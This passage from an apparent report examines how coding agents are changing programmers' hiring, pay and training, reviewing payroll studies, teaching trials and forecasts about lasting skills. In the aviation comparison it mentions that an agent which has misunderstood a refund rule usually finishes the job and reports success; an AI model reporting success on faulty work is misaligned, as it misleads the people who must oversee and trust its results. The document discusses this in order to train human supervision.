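A direct test would add a stage to the Trio experiment after the quiz. Both groups could supervise a current agent on a new Trio program with several hidden faults, and they could ask the agent anything. The researchers would then count the faults each group let through. If people who had learned with AI let through no more faults than the others, the gap in quiz scores would matter much less for supervision. If they let through more, the researchers could check whether the extra faults involved Trio's concepts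 or details that an agent could have explained.

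## What hiring and pay data show

If programmers' most valuable skills are changing, employers should eventually hire and pay differently. Payroll records don't show whether someone is good at reviewing code or designing systems, so researchers mostly compare workers by age and occupation. They assume older programmers have more of the judgement that agents lack.

### The gap for young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how susceptible each one's tasks are to automation by language models and divide them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff.

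Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% relative to the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. AI as Normal Technology explains why an employer might prefer this. Dismissals require severance pay, damage morale and take away knowledge that helps staff use AI well. Ordinary turnover will shrink the workforce within a few years anyway.

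The 19% gap covers more than programmers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, their estimate for young workers barely changed. Coding agents can't have caused most of the gap, because it had already reached 15% only months after they became everyday products. Earlier chat assistants may have contributed.

The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed group in the ADP data. In a large Census Bureau survey, it fell only 2 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. These industries employ many programmers, so the ADP data may be more reliable for programmers than for young workers in general.

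### Programmers' jobs and job advertisements

Young software developers fit the general pattern. Their employment has fallen notably since 2022, while that of older developers has held roughly steady or grown, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research brief *What is really happening to jobs?*

Total programmer employment is still growing, but more slowly. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, defines coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill and compares how fast their employment grew before and after ChatGPT's release.

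| Industries | Annual growth before | Annual growth after |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Those where at least 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Part of the slowdown came from the industries that employ coders, which can struggle for reasons unrelated to AI. To remove that part, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if they had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Suppose an industry has 40 coders among 100 workers and cuts 10% of its other jobs. It should then have 36 coders. If it has only 33, something specific to coders explains the other three lost jobs. After this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

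Slower growth doesn't show that programmers' work is running out. The Boston University research group TPRI (2026) argues that automation makes software cheaper and better, which may lead customers to buy so much more of it that employers need more developers. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

Job advertisements are more encouraging. SIEPR cites figures from the job site Indeed, published in July 2026, showing that advertisements for software developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations. This is compatible with the payroll data if most of the new advertisements are for experienced developers. But the figures cover developers of every level, so they don't show what share of the jobs are open to juniors, or whether employers now ask for code review, architecture, AI tools or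 knowledge of a particular business.

Job advertisements are also an unreliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. Even an accurate count of the skills in advertisements wouldn't show which ones raise pay. If every developer advertisement asks for experience with AI tools, that skill may be too common to raise pay.

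### Results from other countries

The French data also show changes mainly in hiring. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians in all kinds of work, estimates that they are finding jobs at close to the lowest rate in a generation. This suggests that a weak job market is hurting young people generally.

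A general finding about young workers may not hold for young programmers, who are a small share of them. An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. But according to redim.ca's summary of the study, the growth in coding jobs went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

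Two Nordic studies reached different conclusions about generative AI's effect on young workers. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, but researchers found no evidence that it had made young workers particularly vulnerable (*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2026). In Sweden, young people are losing ground in fields related to AI while older workers' employment rises (*Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, Örebro University, 2026). The Swedish researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

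*The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in young Canadians' unemployment to weak hiring. Weak hiring with few dismissals isn't by itself a sign of AI, because a cautious employer in a slow economy also stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone.

### Rival explanations

Higher interest rates could explain when hiring fell. Software and new graduates often cost a company money for years before they earn it any, so both become less attractive when borrowing is expensive. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed, and SIEPR cites their paper as one of two that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI was falling before ChatGPT appeared.

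But the gap for young workers kept widening after interest rates peaked. It also hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. That adjustment is imperfect because it relies on rate changes from before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. With further controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. Interest rates may therefore have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

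Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, so over-hiring doesn't explain the other 17. Over-hiring is harder to rule out for programmers. Crane and Soto show that coder employment is still close to its 2016–2019 trend, so some of the recent slowdown may be a return to that trend.

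A change in American tax law in 2022 made programmers more expensive, because firms could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. For example, if a start-up earns $1 million, spends it all on programmers and can deduct only $100,000 in the first year, it owes tax as though it had made a profit of $900,000.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that the tax change explains their results, since the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This is a good argument about young office workers in general, but the tax change could still have affected programmers, whom the test leaves out. Crane and Soto's adjustment may not remove any such effect either. It accounts for changes that make a whole industry grow or shrink, but this tax made software developers more expensive relative to their coworkers.

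Education also makes AI's effect harder to estimate. People in exposed occupations are more likely to have degrees, and adjusting for this cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

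The best evidence that AI affects employment comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and this link was weaker among older workers. Interest rates or tax rules wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

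Studies of individual firms disagree. According to AI World, a study of 285,000 firms by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring sharply from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. But another study, cited by SIEPR, found that firms' total employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so neither result shows what effect AI had. For instance, a firm that expects to grow may buy AI and recruit experienced staff at the same time.

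### Pay by seniority

Autor and Thompson's expertise model predicts that AI will raise senior programmers' pay and lower juniors', while more people may enter the field. American data don't yet show this. Fewer young people work as developers, but their base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release. That difference had shrunk by 2026. Across all occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay trends by age or exposure to AI.

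Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if firms stop filling lower-paid jobs. For example, when a firm that usually hires one junior at $80,000 and another at $120,000 stops filling the first post, the average for its new juniors rises from $100,000 to $120,000. Among new hires across all occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between young people's starting pay and exposure to AI. Starting pay for older hires rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, which fits the prediction for seniors, but people who stayed with the same employer got smaller raises in those jobs.

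The figures also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can make up much of a senior programmer's income. Employers rarely cut wages quickly, so they may respond to lower demand by hiring fewer people first. The model could still be right about pay, but these data don't yet support it.

### Who pays to train a junior

A firm that trains junior programmers risks losing them to a competitor. The risk is old, but juniors used to repay much of the cost of their training by doing routine work while they learned. Agents now do that work cheaply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

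In this invented example, a junior trains for two years, and the table shows the cost of each year.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the junior's routine work | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Junior's pay | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Senior's time spent teaching | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Firm's loss | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The routine work is worth only $10,000 in the second column because an agent could do it for that price. Once trained, the programmer produces work worth $150,000 a year and earns $130,000, so the firm gains $20,000 a year. At that rate, the firm recovered its $20,000 training cost in one year before agents, but with agents the cost is $200,000 and takes ten years to recover. A competitor that has spent nothing on training can offer the programmer $145,000 and make money immediately.

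Juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. Before agents, a firm could have covered the cost by paying a junior $70,000 a year. With agents, the junior would have to pay the firm $20,000 a year to work there. Some people pay that much for university, but an employer would find it hard to advertise a job that workers must pay to do.

If every firm makes the same calculation, each saves money, but the industry ends up with too few experienced programmers. That shortage would raise senior pay, which would give young people more reason to learn but also make it more expensive for firms to keep the people they have trained. Firms that teach skills that are useless elsewhere, such as the details of an old in-house payment system, are less likely to lose trainees to competitors and should keep training more of them.

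The example assumes that juniors do only what agents can do. A junior who also talks to customers, or who can soon supervise an agent well, might repay their cost as before. SIEPR notes that AI tools often help beginners most. In one trial of GitHub Copilot, programmers finished tasks 56% faster, and the less experienced ones gained the most. But juniors may learn least when they hand the most work to AI, as in the Trio experiment. A firm that wants them to repay their cost quickly may therefore end up with weaker seniors.

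Employment data can't show how much of the fall in junior hiring comes from firms' fear of losing the people they train, because firms would also hire fewer juniors if they needed fewer people to write code. Researchers could compare firms where staff usually stay for ten years with firms where they leave after two. If this fear matters, junior hiring should have fallen more at the firms where staff leave sooner.

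### Skills employers can't yet recognise

Employers can't pay extra for a skill they can't detect. Suppose one applicant can find eight of ten serious faults in an agent's code and another can find five. If interviewers only ask them to write a program, both may get the same offer, and a researcher studying their pay would conclude that skill at checking code is worth nothing.

Employers may also misjudge ability if they rely on confidence or experience. In the experiment by Kaufman's team, neither reliably predicted accuracy. A firm that pays more for years of experience may get better designs or better knowledge of its systems, but not necessarily better checking.

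Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to measuring the value of hard-to-teach skills. They find that employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. But they estimate tacit knowledge partly from how much experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, and they compare whole occupations. Their result therefore can't show whether employers value a programmer's debugging, design or knowledge of customers.

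An employer could give applicants a small program with hidden faults and an agent to help them, then record which faults they miss. To learn whether high scorers let fewer faults through at work, the employer would also need to hire some low scorers for comparison.

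## Ways of training programmers to supervise agents

If most applicants miss serious faults in an agent's code, an employer will have to train people to find them. Researchers have tried several training methods in programming courses, but they have nearly always measured whether students could later write, explain or repair code without AI, rather than how well they supervised an agent. The results therefore help with training supervisors only to the extent that supervising an agent requires the same skills. Most of the studies also used models that are now well out of date.

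### Practice without AI first

The most cautious method is to keep AI away from beginners until they can program by themselves. Without AI, they make their own mistakes and have to find them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how people learn to debug. Bolici, Crowston and colleagues add in *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI* that researchers usually expect people to judge code better if they can write it. But they cite the same two older studies as evidence that students learn to read code before they can write it, so it's still unclear which a course should teach first.

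*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the most relevant test. In it, 78 students and recent bootcamp graduates had up to 90 minutes to build an app for enrolling in university courses. Some worked by hand, some used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and some had to explain the AI's code before they could add it to their program. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and changed each app so that it no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment. Everyone had 30 minutes to repair their app.

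| How people built the app | Average score for the app | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By hand | 65% | 88 min | 69% |
| With AI, freely | 92% | 48 min | 23% |
| With AI, after explaining its code | 89% | 65 min | 62% |

Like the double refund, this is a timing fault. People who had written their own code were three times as likely to fix it as those who had used AI freely. They had also spent 40 minutes longer with their code, and their apps were less complete, so they may have had less to search through.

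The experiment doesn't test the order of teaching, because nobody practised by hand and then moved on to AI. A course that bans AI for the first month therefore relies on a plausible extension of the result. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) describes a compromise at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Students in the university's second programming course may use AI for homework and group projects, but not in the two programming tests or the final exam. This gives them a reason to practise without AI but doesn't require them to.

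### Tutors that hint or question

An AI tutor can give a hint or ask a question instead of supplying the answer, so that the student still has to solve the problem. In the best-known test, described in *AI literacy over tool design* (Azimi, 2026), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students access to a tutor based on GPT-4. Students with an unrestricted version did better during practice than those who had no AI, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints without answers removed the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the hints only kept students from falling behind those who had no AI, which isn't evidence that they improved learning.

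A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), did find an improvement. It followed 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, machine learning and optimisation. Teachers designed AI tools for their own classes, with technical help from the researchers. Classes were randomly assigned to get the tools at once or a term later. Many of the tools questioned students about their reasoning, set extra practice problems, or played a customer or manager whom students had to interview.

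Classes with the tools improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than classes without them on exams taken without AI (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). That effect would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the teachers' knowledge of their own students. But no class used a ready-made tutor, so the trial can't show that tools designed by teachers work better than ready-made ones. It was also too small to show which of the 33 types of tool helped.

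Smaller trials have compared designs directly and found no clear winner. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave each of 132 beginners one of four assistants, none of which would write a complete solution. Two gave brief explanations and two only asked questions, and one of each pair could see the student's code. Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their code 3.5 out of 5 for helping them finish, and rated the others at least 4.1. Nearly a quarter of the students with the lowest-rated assistant turned to another chatbot, although the difference from the other groups could be due to chance. Students may switch to a chatbot that gives answers when their tutor can see the mistake but keeps asking questions. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how well they could later explain a fault they had fixed.

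Azimi compared a coach that gave only hints with free use of AI among 33 master's students at Delft University of Technology. After seven weeks, the two groups had the same assignment scores. The coach allowed 25 hints a session. Some students used them up on the first few problems, while others finished with most of theirs unused. A few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI. In both groups, students who had set their own rules, such as solving a problem first and using AI only to check the answer, did better. They may already have been stronger students, but a teacher could ask everyone to write such a rule and see whether it helps.

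Letting students run and debug code alongside a tutor can also make the tutor more useful. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a learning environment that does this with a teacher-style assistant and an unrestricted assistant. Students who used the learning environment learned the most, but the study had only 54 students in three groups and the systems differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why.

Students will eventually use AI without a tutor to restrain it, so their habits after a course may matter more than their scores during it. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), the difference between a tutor that asked questions and one that improved students' prompts appeared only when students later used AI on their own. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) tested a short lesson in asking AI for help with learning. Students became much better at telling the AI what limits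 to observe, but they had lost about half of that gain some six weeks later, so the lesson may need repeating.

### Explaining or predicting code before accepting it

Students can let AI write the code and still be required to explain it. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, a second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and accepted only those that scored at least 3, which meant explaining why the code worked and not just what it did. People whose explanations failed got guiding questions and tried again. They needed 2.4 attempts on average. The requirement added about 16 minutes, but they still finished 24 minutes sooner than people who coded by hand. Later, 62% of them repaired the fault.

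This is the most encouraging result for any of these methods, but it may overstate the benefit. The prompt included a question about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the app keeps), and the fault people later had to repair was in a state update. They may have learned where to look for that fault rather than how to understand the AI's code in general. A better test would have included a fault in a part of the program the questions didn't cover. Each group also had only 26 people.

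*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from two experiments. In the first, 82 students either used one of seven techniques or just received the code with an explanation. With the most promising technique, students were asked what each step should do before they saw the next line. They averaged 58% on later tasks without AI, compared with 32% for students who received only the code and explanation. With about ten people in each group, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

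In the second experiment, 42 students tried improved versions of two techniques as well as the plain code. They averaged 55% after the step-by-step questions, 58% after the plain code, and 64% after predicting the values of variables and explaining the code. Again, the differences weren't significant. The questions took nearly twice as long as the plain code, and predicting and explaining took more than two and a half times as long. A teacher might still choose one of these techniques, but shouldn't assume that more effort always produces more learning.

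How students write their instructions may also matter. Balepur and colleagues found that students who turned the game's requirements into technical instructions for the agent later scored 74% on questions about their code, while those who pasted in the requirements scored 65%. The two groups started with about the same knowledge of web programming, but only nine students wrote technical instructions.

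A programmer can't explain every line of a change that is thousands of lines long, so an employer could require explanations only for the riskiest parts, such as the code that determines whether a customer gets a refund.

### Planted faults

Today's models solve most beginners' exercises correctly, so students have little reason to inspect the code. Teachers can give them a reason by planting faults in it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with 917 students on an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words, and an AI wrote it. Whenever the code was correct, the system tried to add a small fault, such as counting each item twice, and checked that the faulty version failed at least one test.

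When the first code students saw contained a planted fault, they started by editing the code 68% of the time, and 90% of their first responses led to working code. When the AI had made its own mistake, often because the student's description was wrong, they edited first only 45% of the time, and 51% of their first responses led to working code. The planted faults were small changes to code that already worked, so these figures don't show that planted faults teach more. Many students said the exercise made them more careful, but Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test the students' skill afterwards.

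The students could also see that a test had failed, so they were practising repair more than detection. A supervisor has to notice faults like the double refund while every test passes, so the faulty code in a supervision course should pass the visible tests. Some exercises should contain no fault, because students who expect one every time may learn to reject sound code.

Planted faults can frustrate students. In the first experiment by Kazemitabaar's team, students who had to find errors in the AI's code rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for those who simply received the code. Several found the errors more confusing than instructive. The students had no debugging tools, which a course could easily provide.

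### Reading, specifying and testing first

Mary Shaw, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told IBM Think that writers and musicians study existing works first, while programming students write code before they have read much of it. She wants courses to teach students to read code written by other people or machines. Michael Hilton, who also teaches at Carnegie Mellon, emphasises property-based testing, in which students state a general rule and a tool checks it against many generated cases. For the refund job, the rule might be that refunds never exceed the payment. The tool could try thousands of orders in seconds but might still miss the double refund.

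Reading and specifying are sensible skills to teach, but there is little evidence on how to teach them. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a curriculum built around verification and lists testing it as future work. Pinto and colleagues found in autumn 2026 that merely requiring students to write specifications in a course may not teach them how.

In *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with agents. They had to write a dated specification for each part before the agent coded it. But agents wrote 69% of the specifications, sometimes from a prompt of only a few words, and only 39% of the added lines could be traced to any specification. Most students said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent. Three pairs reached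 the target size, all by adding code that the application never used. One pair rewrote its project history to make its specifications look older.

The target encouraged some of this, since students can't read 100,000 lines of code in a week. A better assignment might have students interview a shop owner, then write a two-page specification of the refund button in a room without AI. Students who had read more of their generated code also felt more ownership of it, so teachers could keep applications small enough for students to read in the time they have.

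Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, summarise two round-tables of researchers and engineers, held in Singapore on 19 January and in New York on 3 June 2026. Each had about 30 to 40 participants, from universities and from companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon. Roychoudhury and colleagues propose three skills that future engineers should learn:

- Turning what users want into executable specifications, which a computer can check, and judging whether they are right.
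- Organising several agents into a reliable process, with limits that the agents can't evade.
- Managing cognitive debt, which builds up when people stop understanding why their software works as it does.

Participants in the two round-tables don't think every engineer needs to become an expert in proofs. They expect agents to write more of the specifications and organise more of the work, leaving people to judge the results. But the programmers in Kaufman's experiment did no better than chance at recognising wrong assertions, so people would have to learn this skill. The round-tables are good evidence of what some experts think, but neither tested a way of teaching these skills.

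### Supervised work on live systems

Juniors could also learn by supervising agents on real software while a senior watches. A junior at the web shop might write down what is wrong with an agent's change before seeing the senior's review, then release a small part of the change and track customers' complaints. Unlike most exercises, this would expose juniors to customer requests that nobody anticipated. The senior could limit any damage by releasing the change to 1% of customers first and keeping a way to switch it off.

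This method is only a proposal, because none of the trials above tested it. Real work also gives uneven practice. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault, a junior who reviews five changes a week will see only two or three a year. Faults planted in a copy of the system would give juniors more practice at finding them, while the live work would teach them about customers and consequences.

### How pilots keep their skills

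Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. American rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and pilots regularly practise handling failures in simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on suitable flights, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors.

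To see which flying skills fade when pilots rely on automation, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising failed instruments. The study didn't randomly assign pilots to practise, so it can't show how much practice prevents the loss. But it suggests that a programmer who relies on agents might still be able to write a loop after years without doing so, but struggle to follow what a large program is doing. Programmers may therefore benefit more from practising fault diagnosis than from spending the same time typing routine code.

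The comparison with programming has limits. When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm alerts the pilots to take over, but an agent that has misunderstood the refund rule usually finishes the job and reports success. Programmers therefore need to practice noticing problems as well as handling them. Simulator exercises also stay useful for decades because an airliner keeps flying in much the same way, whereas agents may stop making a given mistake within months, which would make exercises on that mistake obsolete.

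Realistic practice is often cheaper for programmers than for pilots. A flight simulator costs millions, but a team can often copy its own software, restore the version that caused an old failure, and ask a new employee to find the fault.

### What universities and employers have changed

American universities began offering many more courses on programming with AI in 2025. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found 23 advanced courses that require students to use AI for graded work. They include Stanford's The Modern Software Developer (autumn 2025), the University of Utah's Vibe Coding (spring 2026) and the University of Michigan's Applied Agentic Software Engineering (autumn 2026).

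These courses emphasise building things. Of the 12 with published learning objectives, five aimed to teach students to evaluate software or AI output, two to decide when to trust AI, and one to debug systematically. Among 14 courses with conventional grading, projects typically counted for half the grade, and only three had a supervised test. Without one, instructors in the other 11 will find it hard to tell whether a student understands the project or relied on a good agent.

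Other courses are changing their exams. Geng and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which computing teachers reported more oral exams, more supervised tests and less weight on homework. Such exams show what students know and may encourage them to study, but they don't teach students to supervise agents.

There is less detail about training by employers. Hilton says that junior engineers now spend more time assessing, integrating and correcting AI-written code than writing their own. This work trains them only if somebody tells them which faults they missed.

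### Training for a moving boundary

Agent tools can change within days in ways that break existing instructions, according to *Agentic Education* (2026), which proposes a curriculum that updates itself. Students would still have to relearn the instructions when they change.

Tool-specific training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. In a hypothetical example, learning an agent's current features takes 8 hours and saves a programmer 4 hours a month for six months, until the features change. Learning how overlapping jobs interfere with each other takes 40 hours and saves 1 hour a month for ten years. Both kinds of training save three times as many hours as they take.

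| | Tool features | Overlapping jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours of training | 8 | 40 |
| Hours saved in total | 24 | 120 |
| Net gain | 16 | 80 |
| Net gain after two years, with tool training every six months | 64 | −16 |

An employer whose staff leave after two years would rather pay for four short courses on tools. A student with a long career ahead has more reason to learn the fundamentals, and may have to learn them before starting work. In this example, universities should spend most of their time on fundamentals, and employers should give their staff short, frequent retraining.

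Fundamentals can lose their value too. If agents become reliable at finding timing faults, knowing about overlapping jobs may save people time for only two years instead of ten. Knowledge is more likely to stay useful if it has several uses. Someone who understands overlapping jobs can find the double refund, ask an agent to test for it, and judge whether a proof covers simultaneous requests. Memorising the menu for starting a second agent helps only with that task. Learning to ask customers what they want should also stay useful for as long as customers are entitled to decide.

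When a new model comes out, employers could test it on last year's planted faults. They could then drop the exercises on faults it catches every time, unless staff still need to understand those faults to approve the work. None of the trials compared frequent retraining with a single longer course, but the lesson in prompting lost half its effect in six weeks, which is a reason to try short refreshers.

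### A twelve-week course

This sketch is for students who have already taken one programming course. They work on the refund button throughout.

| Weeks | What students do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write and repair a simple version without AI | Partly tested: hand-coding helped with later repairs, but nobody tested doing it before AI |
| 3 | Read unfamiliar code and predict what it will do | Tested: no significant benefit |
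| 4 | Practise timing faults with a tutor that their teacher designed | Tested: such tutors helped on average in other subjects |
| 5–6 | Interview a shop owner, write a specification by hand and turn it into tests | Untested |
| 7–8 | Use an agent, but explain risky code before accepting it | Tested: large benefit in one small trial with an older model |
| 9–10 | Review agents' changes, some with planted faults that pass the tests | Untested in this form: the Auckland exercise showed students failing tests and didn't measure later skill |
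| 11 | Learn the current agent's settings and organise several agents | Untested |
| 12 | Release a small change to a live shop with an experienced programmer | Untested |

Nobody has tested the combination or the number of weeks for each part. The week on specific tools comes late so that its material is still current when students start work.

The final exam would have two parts. In the first, students would repair a fault without AI. The second would resemble the hidden-fault test for job applicants, except that students would also lose marks for rejecting sound changes. If a student did badly on the first part and well on the second, that would be a reason to shorten weeks 1 and 2.

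A university with several classes could use the same exam to test the course. It could have a randomly chosen half of the classes review planted faults in weeks 9 and 10 while the others spend those weeks building more features with the agent. If both groups let through the same number of faults on the exam, the university could drop the exercise.

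## Predictions about human skills and how earlier ones fared

A course can do well in such a trial and still teach skills that nobody needs by the time its students look for work. Programmers, forecasters and AI companies disagree about which skills will last. Some gave dates for their predictions, so we can check whether they were right.

### Judgement, requirements and design

The view that people will keep the hardest part of programming goes back at least to Fred Brooks's 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. *Yes silver bullet* (2019) explains that Brooks distinguished essential complexity, which is part of the problem itself, from accidental complexity, which comes from people's imperfect ways of solving it. In the web shop, deciding what to refund on a three-for-two offer is essential, while working around an awkward payment library is accidental. As with Amdahl's law, a tool that removes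 all the accidental complexity still leaves the essential part.

Several experienced programmers now apply this reasoning to agents. In *It Still Takes a Programmer*, Dave Thomas, co-founder of the publisher The Pragmatic Bookshelf, compares programmers to book editors, because the business side has plenty of ideas but little structure, and the programmer arranges and polishes those ideas and cuts what doesn't work. Thomas thinks AI is good at local changes but loses sight of the whole system. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) expects agents to take over execution completely, but to need help judging which problems are worth solving and to struggle with taste, the ability to tell what is good. He argues that labs train agents on well-posed problems, while most real problems aren't well posed, which is close to the verifiability argument.

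Laurie Voss, a developer, expects agents to do much more. In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Voss assumes that they will review, test and run software as well as write it, and that people's remaining job will be to find out what users want.

But Brooks's distinction is about kinds of difficulty, so it doesn't imply that people must handle the essential kind. An agent that interviews the shop's owner and proposes three refund rules is already dealing with essential complexity. Paxton accepts that AI will increasingly write the design documents too. METR's graders saw clear improvement within a year on one kind of work that no program can score.

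Defenders of this view can correctly answer that even a perfect agent would have to ask the owner what they want, because the owner's wishes aren't in any training data. That guarantees a role for the owner, but programmers will keep the work only if they get more useful answers from the owner than an agent would, or think of questions that neither the owner nor the agent would raise.

### No skill is safe for long

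Paul Dix, the founder of the database company InfluxData, thinks that writing code by hand and having other people review it will both die out. In *The end of programming* (2026), he bases this partly on Bun's 11-day move to Rust, and expects people to review what a program does without reading its code. The computer scientist Matt Welsh goes further in O'Reilly's *The Future of Programming with Matt Welsh*. He expects people to tell a language model what they want and the model to do it directly, with no program in between. The shop would then have no refund code, but the owner could still compare refunds with payments every night.

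The best argument for this position comes from Cotra, who doesn't fully accept it. A one-hour job, such as fixing a failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long job is much easier to divide, and teams always split up projects that take years. Few software projects therefore require one long chain of dependent steps, as a hard proof can. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide up the work while others did the parts, and together they might keep making progress on a project of any size.

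Somebody has to divide the work well, though, and Cotra thinks people still benefit from an understanding of the whole project that no list of tickets contains. Dividing a six-month project into tickets that workers without that understanding could complete might take two months.

Cotra replies that agents are inexpensive to run and can keep at repetitive work, so they can keep far better records than human teams do. A two-month task also differs from shorter ones only in length, and is about three doublings beyond the working week that recent models can manage on checkable tasks. The argument is therefore strong for projects with a clear goal, such as a port to another language, but much weaker when the goal changes as people see the early versions.

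### Accountability

However good the agents become, people might also keep a role because others hold them responsible. On a podcast episode described in Dev Interrupted's *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), Dexter Horthy, Aloke Desai and Dan Lines discuss why a person must own every pull request. The engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026) that people should settle the product's purpose, design and required standard, and that code still needs a human owner before it ships. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani pictures many agents submitting work to a single review step, with a person responsible for the whole process. Rachel Laycock of the consultancy Thoughtworks reaches a similar conclusion in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, where people without technical training create software,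 agents carry out the work and engineers govern it.

This position treats approval as a reserved task, so people don't have to be better than agents at anything.

A named approver does little good, though, if they can't judge the work. An employee who had to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, so they could be blamed for a change they hadn't had time to understand. One person can also be responsible for a great many agents, so the rule might preserve very few jobs.

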